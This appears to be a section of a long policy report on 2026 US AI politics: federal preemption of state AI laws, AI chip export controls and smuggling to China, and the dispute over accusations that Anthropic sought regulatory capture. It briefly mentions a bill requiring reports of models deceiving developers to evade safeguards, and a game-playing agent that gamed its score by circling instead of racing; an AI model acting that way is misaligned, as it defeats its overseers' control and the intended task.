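ARI refused, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. The group also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed the preemption clause but liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which sounds as if he would accept preemption in return for enough federal protection. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

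Steinhauser and Bullock hold similar positions, but Carson's objection applies even to a one-to-one trade. A narrow bargain would stop states from regulating frontier AI, where they may most need to pass stronger rules as models improve. Bullock also worries about locking in rules from 2026, but he would accept that risk on a narrow subject because he thinks the states can't do the harder work anyway. Whether to trade therefore depends a good deal on whether Congress would ever update the law, and its record on AI since 2025 supports Carson's objection.

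### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan moved towards the critics with the FRONTIER Act, which they and four colleagues introduced on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would bar new state obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is close to Bullock's one-to-one trade. Developers would have to report incidents including loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

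On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats had just won the House, which strengthened her position. But the narrowing in July came before the election. Pressure from ARI and other critics may have contributed to it, as may child-safety groups and Democratic colleagues.

| Proposal (2026) | State laws it would override | What it offers on frontier AI |
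|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | All regulation of AI development, and other "undue burdens" | Expertise in national security agencies; no new regulator |
| Great American AI Act, June | Laws "specifically regulating" development, for three years | Safety frameworks, licensed auditors, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers in three areas | Much the same, under a new Commerce Department official |
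| Senate draft, September | State AI laws | A duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models |
| Trahan's revision, November | Only laws less protective than the federal one | The FRONTIER Act's rules as a minimum |

The Senate draft offers safety advocates more than any other proposal, though it may also take the most away from them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described it as combining a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. Letting Washington block unsafe models is much closer to what ControlAI wanted in 2025 than anything the administration was willing to consider then.

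None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act is the leading bill in the House, which Democrats take over in January. Trahan's floor would meet Carson's main objection but give companies much less uniformity than they wanted, because California could keep adding requirements. It also leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Trump, whose signature the bill would normally need, has asked Congress to keep states out of AI development entirely.

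## Advocates and the export of AI chips to China

Safety advocates clashed with the administration over state laws from the start, but they expected to agree with it on chips. Trump had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in his first term, and his officials constantly talked about beating China at AI. Yet from May 2025 to the summer of 2026, the administration mostly loosened export controls on AI chips. It tightened them sharply only in November 2026, during a scandal at Nvidia, the company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips.

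### Why advocates care where chips go

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and running it for millions of users takes many more. Governments can control chips more easily than algorithms because chips are physical objects that officials can count, license or stop at a border, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

Advocates have three reasons for wanting to keep these chips out of China. The simplest is to slow a rival, so that the Chinese military and Chinese developers have weaker AI. The administration's China hawks shared this view, and people can hold it without believing in catastrophic AI risk.

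Another argument for export controls is that they preserve a lead that American developers could use to work on safety. A company a year ahead can stop for a few months to fix a dangerous model, but one only three weeks ahead probably won't. However, no export rule requires a company to use its lead this way, and an administration committed to dominance was unlikely to ask companies to do so.

The last reason is to make a future agreement enforceable. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, each would need to check that the other was not training models in secret, and the easiest way would be to track where the chips are. MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities.

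These aims can conflict. Someone who wants a long American lead cares about China's total computing power, while someone planning for a treaty might prefer a tracked chip in Shanghai to an untracked one in Malaysia. Cutting China off could even make a treaty less likely, if China responds by making chips that no outsider can trace. In 2025 the groups could mostly ignore the conflict, because all three aims gave them reason to oppose the sales that Nvidia wanted.

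### From the Diffusion Rule to the H20

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. The rule's caps on chip sales largely exempted close allies. Officials called the rule bureaucratic and bad for relations with friendly governments. The decision went against the March filings of both ARI and IAPS. The older controls on China survived, but there was now less to stop a firm in Southeast Asia from passing on or renting chips to Chinese customers.

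Advocates had done better in April, when officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, a step IAPS and IFP had asked for a month earlier. Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that officials had included the H20 in a trade deal over magnets, which American manufacturers need and China had been withholding.

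The AI Action Plan came out nine days after Nvidia's announcement. It told agencies to look into verifying the location of advanced chips and to watch for smuggling, so the administration was promising stricter enforcement while relaxing the rule on one of the main chips China wanted.

In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The legal basis was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging fees for licence applications. The deal also made little sense as security policy, because if the H20 would help the Chinese military, paying the US Treasury would not reduce the harm, and otherwise there was no reason to require a licence.

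The U.S. government collected very little, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. China's internet regulator had summoned the company in July over supposed security risks, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. If tracking was the regulator's real concern, the campaign for chip tracking did more to stop H20 sales than the campaign to ban them.

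### The H200, and the numbers

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25%. Officials collected the money as a tariff by routing the chips through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The controls mainly use a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The table compares the H20 and H200 with the B300, a Blackwell-generation chip that was Nvidia's best at the time of the announcement.

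| | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | About 2,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,824 | About 60,000 |
| Compared with the 4,800 threshold | Half | 3.3 times | 12.5 times |

The B300's score is for 4-bit operations, at which it is unusually good. At 16 bits it would be about 40,000.

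A lower tier of controls starts at a score of 2,400 for some chips, and the H20 scores 2,368. To restrict it in April 2025, officials had to write to Nvidia directly and cite the chip's memory and connection speeds. Memory speed matters because a model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but reads from memory nearly as fast as the H200, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

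The H200 is good at both. IFP estimated in December 2025 that Chinese developers could use H200s to build supercomputers about as good as the best American ones, though training on them would cost roughly 50% more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose company competes with those developers, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

BIS wrote Trump's decision into a rule in January 2026. It would consider licence applications case by case, instead of refusing them by default, for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. These limits covered the H200 but not Blackwell chips. An exporter could sell China at most half as many of a given chip as it had sold in the United States. It also had to certify that the sales would not cause shortages for American buyers and have an independent American laboratory test the chips.

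Few H200s reached China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, telling Congress in July that exports so far were "minimal". Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Exports were low because China was refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips.

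In August China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter.

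### The letter and the smuggling research

On July 28, 2025, two weeks after the H20 reversal, 20 former officials and security experts wrote to Lutnick asking him to undo it. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that the H20 ran AI models too well to be the outdated chip officials had described, and that the Chinese military would benefit from it. The letter did not mention human extinction. Lutnick did not change the policy.

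In June 2025 Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of IFP published a report on chip smuggling with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because the estimate rests on indirect evidence such as press reports and resale listings. But even the low end contradicted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said in May that there was no evidence of diversion. That month Nvidia also mocked Anthropic for telling "tall tales" about chips smuggled in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters.

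Prosecutors supported the researchers. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

In December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang maintained that the company had followed the law and could not control what happened further down the supply chain.

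### The case for selling

David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, and Nvidia argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Chinese programmers who write for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software and would find it expensive to switch. If Nvidia left, they argued, Huawei would get those customers and their money, improve its own chips and eventually sell them around the world. Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang said in October 2025 that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips from 95% to zero, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was a disservice to the United States.

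This is a serious argument, and it overlaps with what some advocates want, because a country that relies on American chips has something to lose if it breaks an agreement. But it works only if China agrees to stay dependent and Huawei is short of customers. Huawei's main problem in 2025 was making enough chips, because separate controls restricted the machines and memory it needs. Chinese companies could have bought everything Huawei made and Nvidia's chips as well. Beijing then turned away most of the H200s. This counts against Sacks's theory, but it also meant that the large shipments advocates had warned about were slow to come.

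Nvidia also attacked the people behind the controls. In September 2025 it called the Diffusion Rule a self-defeating policy based on "doomer science fiction" and accused pundits of feeding Congress fake news about chip shortages. In January 2026 Sacks endorsed a social media post that blamed a new chip bill on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff.

The charge about doomers is partly true. Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI risk have argued for chip controls for years, and some worked at think tanks that advised Biden's officials. But Biden's security officials imposed the first controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and justified them mainly as a response to China's military modernisation. The bills of 2025 and 2026 came from Republicans such as Tom Cotton and Jim Banks, who are not known as doomers. Whether the controls work also doesn't depend on why their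 supporters want them.

### Three bills

**The GAIN AI Act**, which Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren championed in 2025, would have required companies to certify, before selling an advanced chip to China, that they had offered it to American buyers first and that no American buyers were waiting for orders. Since American demand far exceeded supply, this could have worked almost like a ban, and it sounded like "America First". ARI campaigned for the bill. Microsoft and Anthropic also supported it, and stood to benefit because they buy or rent enormous numbers of chips.

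The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The vote, 77 to 20, was on the whole bill. Huang met Trump and Republican senators in early December, and days later the negotiators left the act out of the final text. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Banks later put the company's spending at $5 million. Trump announced the H200 sales the day after the text came out. The January rule's condition about American shortages resembles the act's main idea, but the rule let exporters sell once they had signed the certificate.

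The Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in May 2025, deals with chips that have already left the country. Under the draft, exporters could show where their chips are through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

IAPS had published research on the signal method in 2024. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Beijing cannot be made to appear next to a server in Singapore. The method cannot locate a chip that a smuggler has unplugged,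 though the lack of a reply would itself be suspicious. It also does not prevent a chip in Singapore from doing work for a Chinese customer over the internet.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. By the end of November Nvidia was requiring some overseas customers to install its own tracking software.

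**The AI OVERWATCH Act** would treat chip exports somewhat like arms sales by giving Congress 30 days to block a licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Congress blocks arms sales by joint resolution, which the president can veto, so if the Act works the same way, opponents of a sale would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Banks got a version into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The version in the December negotiations goes further and bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reports.

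The Senate's bill also included the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Nvidia and AMD had lobbied successfully against chip provisions a year earlier, and Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that in September they were again lobbying the White House to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions.

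### November 2026

In November, a scandal intervened when reports emerged of an undisclosed relationship between Huang and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the government was investigating over chip smuggling. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang left his post, and the board later reinstated him. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

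The political effect was immediate. By November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) was reporting that the affair had improved the bills' chances. Six days later BIS filed a new rule, which took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes two changes that matter most here:

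- A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The new licence requirements restore part of the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had given up 18 months earlier. The remote access requirement closes a large gap, because Chinese developers had been able to rent abroad the chips they could not import. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. In January, the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to bring remote access under export controls.

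BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Agencies don't usually say this in a press release, which suggests that the push came from outside the Commerce Department. The day after the filing, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The January policy still seems to allow case-by-case licences for these chips, so for now Nvidia's own decision is keeping new H200s out.

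On December 3, shortly before Huang testified, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding the three chip measures to the final defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time he had signalled support for them. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of December 4, the final text was unpublished, and the bill still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature.

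### Advocates who oppose the controls

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think that chip controls make one more likely. They believe the controls signal to Chinese leaders that the United States sees AI as a contest for supremacy, which gives those leaders a reason to race. They also believe the controls reduce the trust that a treaty would need and push China to build a chip industry that no outsider can monitor.

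Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made part of this case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help to start one. Such talk was common at the December hearing. Scott opened it by declaring that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", and did not mention that the winner might fail to control the technology (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

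Supporters of the controls answer that China set out to make its own chips years before 2022 and would be doing so even without the controls. They also think a future president could relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous AI. That is possible in principle, but in the one clear trade so far, controls were relaxed in return for magnets.

Warren's position is more consistent than Scott's or Sacks's. She backs all three measures in the defence bill, and told the same hearing that the United States must also rein in its own AI development. Export controls could produce a lead that somebody uses for safety if the country also shows restraint at home. But when its policy is to go as fast as possible, they mostly produce a faster American race, and the objection to them is hard to answer. That objection has much less force against keeping chips from the Chinese military, which is a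 reasonable aim whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

### What advocates changed

Advocates lost most of the decisions of 2025. They could not save or reform the Diffusion Rule. They got the H20 restriction they had asked for, but security officials had been considering one since the Biden administration, and the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 had made it more urgent. The restriction was reversed after three months. Nvidia's lobbying and the trade talks both contributed to the reversal, and Lutnick's remark about magnets is unusually direct evidence that the talks played a part. The GAIN AI Act is the clearest case of a company defeating the advocates, since the measure had passed the Senate but was dropped after Nvidia campaigned against it.

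Advocates may have helped to keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China. In October 2025 IFP published a detailed case against selling a cut-down Blackwell chip there, and Trump did not approve the sale. But the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and other senior officials reportedly also advised him against it, and they had much better access to him than the advocates did.

The November 2026 rule and the December agreement in Congress are closer to what advocates had wanted. The scandal is the best explanation for their timing, but it explains their content less well. When senators wanted to act, they already had bills drafted over two years, a tested argument about smuggling, and a tracking method that a safety group had helped develop. Without that work, Congress might only have held hearings.

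But the allies who sponsored the bills were China hawks, and they wrote the bills for their own purposes. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales serves the aim of slowing a rival and perhaps of keeping a lead. Only the location tracking would be of much use to a treaty, and Congress designed it to catch smugglers.

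## The accusation of regulatory capture and Anthropic's answer

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI to get regulation that would help the company. Nvidia had earlier dismissed a chip rule as "doomer science fiction," but Sacks was attacking a company's motives. His accusation draws on regulatory capture, a respected idea in economics, though he used only part of it. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long reply that answered some of Sacks's claims and avoided the rest.

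### What economists mean by capture

Discussions of regulatory capture usually start with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by University of Chicago economist George Stigler. It argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Only the state can force people to do things, so a company that can steer that power has an advantage no competitor can match.

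Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. Limits on new competitors are better than cash, because new companies soon arrive to claim a share of the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since 1938. Voters tolerate such rules because each of them loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter, while the industry has a lot at stake.

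The theory has well-known weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and that some of his language exaggerates the power of business. His evidence can also be explained without industry influence. He found that in the 1930s states allowed heavier trucks where railways carried freight over longer distances, and inferred that railways fought trucks only where the two competed for short trips. But those states may have had fewer people, and so less to fear from heavy trucks. A rule can also benefit both an industry and the public.

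Stigler also thought that the largest companies don't always win, because politicians give small firms more weight than the market does. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%.

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added campaigners to the theory of regulatory capture in 1983. *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a good public reason to vote for the laws.

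Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle explained that one can spot a bootlegger by looking at the details of the rule. Bootleggers want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not on drinking it. Established manufacturers likewise prefer pollution rules that are stricter for new plants than for old ones. Yandle also described bootleggers in "Baptist costumes", such as the corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy by talking about global warming.

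Anthropic's accusers rely on Stigler's claim that established companies want barriers to entry, and on Yandle's bootlegger, who disguises self-interest as concern for the public. They tend to leave out Yandle's Baptists, who sincerely support regulation, and the advice to check the details. "Capture" is also a slightly odd word for what Sacks described, because there was no federal AI regulator to capture in 2025. He was accusing Anthropic of trying to obtain new rules, mostly from the states.

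### From Clark's essay to the "woke AI" post

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, he argued, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

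Clark had three main reasons for his fear. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier ones. AI tools had begun to write parts of the code for training their successors. And developers still could not reliably give a system the goals they intended. To illustrate this last problem, he recalled an experiment that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. An AI agent playing a boat-racing game never finished the race because it had learned to score by driving in circles, hitting walls and setting itself on fire.

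Clark's policy requests were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders, and the public to demand information from companies, including details about misaligned systems. He did not name a bill or ask for licensing. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that policy ideas and a transparency regime should be ready when the crisis came. This helps his accusers, because a suspicious reader could take it as a plan to turn fear into regulation, although anyone who honestly expected a crisis would probably give the same advice.

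Sacks quoted the essay the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. In a public reply to Sacks, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #138 Part 2*, Clark offered to work with him on a federal standard and compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine.

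Sacks did not take up the offer. Lee's Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) attributed the attack to frustration that had been "building for months". Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and noted that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. In his view, Anthropic had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". He had some grounds for this. According to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025), Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

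Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, extended the charge to the nonprofits. He said an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, and suggested that its members were angry about losing influence. He also raised fair questions about groupthink, asking how many people at these organisations put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10% and why so many AI forecasters depended on funders like Open Philanthropy, a large backer of safety research. Groupthink is a different problem from capture and can affect people who have nothing to gain.

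On October 20 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He said that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. He added that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, backed Sacks with the word "Indeed".

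The suspicion went back at least to Vance's Paris speech in February, when he said that if a "massive incumbent" asked for safety regulations, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit (Kowatek, *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*). Vance was talking about large companies in general, whereas Sacks claimed that the rules would benefit Anthropic in particular.

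### The argument and its gap

Sacks did not spell out his reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. Fear of AI leads to regulation.
2. Regulation burdens small companies more than large ones.
3. Anthropic is large, so it gains when regulation holds back smaller competitors.
4. Therefore Anthropic spreads fear as a strategy.

The last step, about motive, does not follow from the first three, which are about effects. A company that sells smoke alarms gains when people worry about fires, but it may still believe that fires are dangerous. To show that the warnings were a strategy, Sacks needed evidence that Anthropic's leaders doubt them or would drop them if they stopped being useful, but his posts contained none.

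Most of the available evidence on motive suggests that Anthropic's safety concerns are sincere. Clark and Amodei wrote about the burning boat more than four years before Anthropic existed. Semafor's technology editor, who said he had spent many years weighing corporate "BS", concluded that the two men "aren't faking it" (Albergotti 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks this makes the company hypocritical, because it keeps building the technology and benefits from presenting safety as a problem to be solved.

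Critics of the AI industry often make another charge that is easy to confuse with Sacks's. 404 Media notes that many of them find frightening talk about AI self-serving because it makes AI companies seem more powerful and valuable. That would be marketing, and it could work even if no legislature passed a law.

Sacks's case would have been much stronger without the claim about motive. Under Yandle's theory, it hardly matters whether Clark is a Baptist or a bootlegger, since a sincere company can still support rules that happen to benefit it. Officials should examine those rules carefully. The second step of Sacks's argument is also often true. Even worthwhile safety rules can weigh most on small companies, as Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's work, has pointed out, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford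 the required trials far more easily than small ones can, and many smaller banks closed after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010.

The other two steps are weaker. State legislators had many reasons of their own to regulate AI, including child safety and discrimination. Mowshowitz, who is openly hostile to Sacks, could recall only one state bill that Anthropic had endorsed outright, California's SB 53. Even combined with the company's lobbying against the federal moratorium, that endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a national wave of legislation. And whether Anthropic gains from a law depends on whom the law covers.

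404 Media also criticized the accusers, arguing that Sacks and Musk had found a better way to shape regulation in their own interest, by working directly for the president. This is a reasonable complaint about hypocrisy, but it does not show that Sacks and Musk were wrong about Anthropic.

### Amodei's reply, claim by claim

Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* on October 21, 2025. It referred only to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company's policies, and did not name Sacks or mention Clark's essay.

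Amodei began with Anthropic's agreement with the administration. The company had publicly praised the AI Action Plan, supported Trump's efforts to expand energy supply, and joined a White House pledge on healthcare, and he had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. The claim about the plan is accurate but selective. In July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* had welcomed its measures on infrastructure and safety testing but insisted that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed. These points answer the charge that Anthropic was a "foe" of the administration reasonably well, but they don't rebut the charge of capture, because a company that wanted to shape regulation would also try to get on well with officials.

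Amodei's point about federal contracts does not address the accusation of regulatory capture either. He cited a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million, an offer of Claude to the whole federal government for $1, and the use of Claude on classified networks. These show that parts of the government trusted the company's products. Sacks had cited a similar fact, the government's approval of Claude, to show that he was not persecuting anyone.

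Amodei was more direct about state laws, the subject of Sacks's most specific accusation. He repeated his preference for a national standard but wrote that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so Anthropic had supported SB 53. This partly answers Sacks by explaining why a company that prefers federal rules would back a state law. But Amodei also called the ten-year moratorium, which Anthropic had opposed, "a single proposed amendment". That phrase makes the disagreement sound minor, even though preemption was one of Sacks's main concerns.

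Anthropic's preference for a national standard is also weaker evidence against the accusation than it might seem. Yandle observed that companies with national markets often like uniform federal rules, which can keep new competitors out across the country. A federal standard could be good policy and still benefit Anthropic.

Amodei's best answer to the capture charge was that SB 53 was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had supported this threshold and proposed an early version of it. A company trying to use the law against start-ups would be unlikely to do that. "Exempt" is slightly too strong, since smaller developers of frontier models still have some lighter duties under the law. Sacks could also reply that a company helping to design its own regulation is what Stigler described. But Yandle's test is to look at the details of a regulation,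 and this detail favours small competitors.

Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This argument holds for companies that build products on Claude, but it is less convincing for companies that might train a rival to Claude, which an established developer would want to keep out. The revenue threshold protects these potential rivals better than Anthropic's goodwill does, because a new developer can raise and spend billions before it has $500 million in sales.

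Amodei also responded to the argument that state rules would let China win the AI race. He wrote that the greater danger was selling China advanced American chips, and that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. This shifted the discussion to a subject on which Anthropic had Republican allies, and he named two, Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. The lost revenue is some evidence that the company does not always put money first, though it still had a commercial interest in chip controls.

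On political bias, Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less biased than most other leading companies' models. A Stanford study from May found that users rated many competitors' models as more slanted. This was a good reply to the claim that Claude was uniquely left-wing, and the conservative source was well chosen. But Sacks had complained that Anthropic was bringing in "Woke AI" through state regulation, and a chatbot's political leanings are little evidence for or against that. Amodei could have pointed out that SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, not a model's politics.

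Amodei said little about the accusation of fear-mongering, which had started the dispute. He wrote that the company believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" and that the stakes were high. He did not defend Clark's essay or explain why he thought advanced AI might be dangerous, although that explanation would have been the most relevant to the question of motive.

### Accommodation in tone

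Amodei mostly accommodated the administration in his statement. He used Trump's new name for the Defense Department, the "Department of War", wrote of winning "the AI race", and said Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing. He opened by agreeing with Vance that AI policy should maximise the good and minimise the harm, and closed by quoting him. Nolan read this as using the vice president's words against Sacks. That was clever, but Vance had voiced the same suspicion of large companies as Sacks in Paris.

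Amodei kept his policy positions, however. He still supported SB 53, defended his opposition to the moratorium, and criticised chip sales that the administration had allowed. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) similarly described the company as doing damage control while keeping its old positions. 404 Media was harsher and wrote that Amodei "directly grovels to Trump".

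That description is unkind but not baseless. The flattery weakened Anthropic's answer, because the company responded to doubts about the sincerity of its warnings with a list of contracts and White House events. Still, a company with government customers had good reason to avoid a personal fight with the president's AI adviser, and Amodei did not give up any of the policies in dispute.

Hoffman had defended the company the day before the statement, so he was not responding to it. Sacks does not seem to have replied to the statement publicly. In November he broadened the accusation, blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by wealthy effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, according to Fortune (2025). The statement's conciliatory tone won Anthropic no lasting goodwill. Fortune (2026) reported that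 by June 2026 the company was having a much rougher time with the administration than OpenAI was. In August 2026 Amodei was again answering critics, this time over remarks an investor had made on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, according to Fortune.

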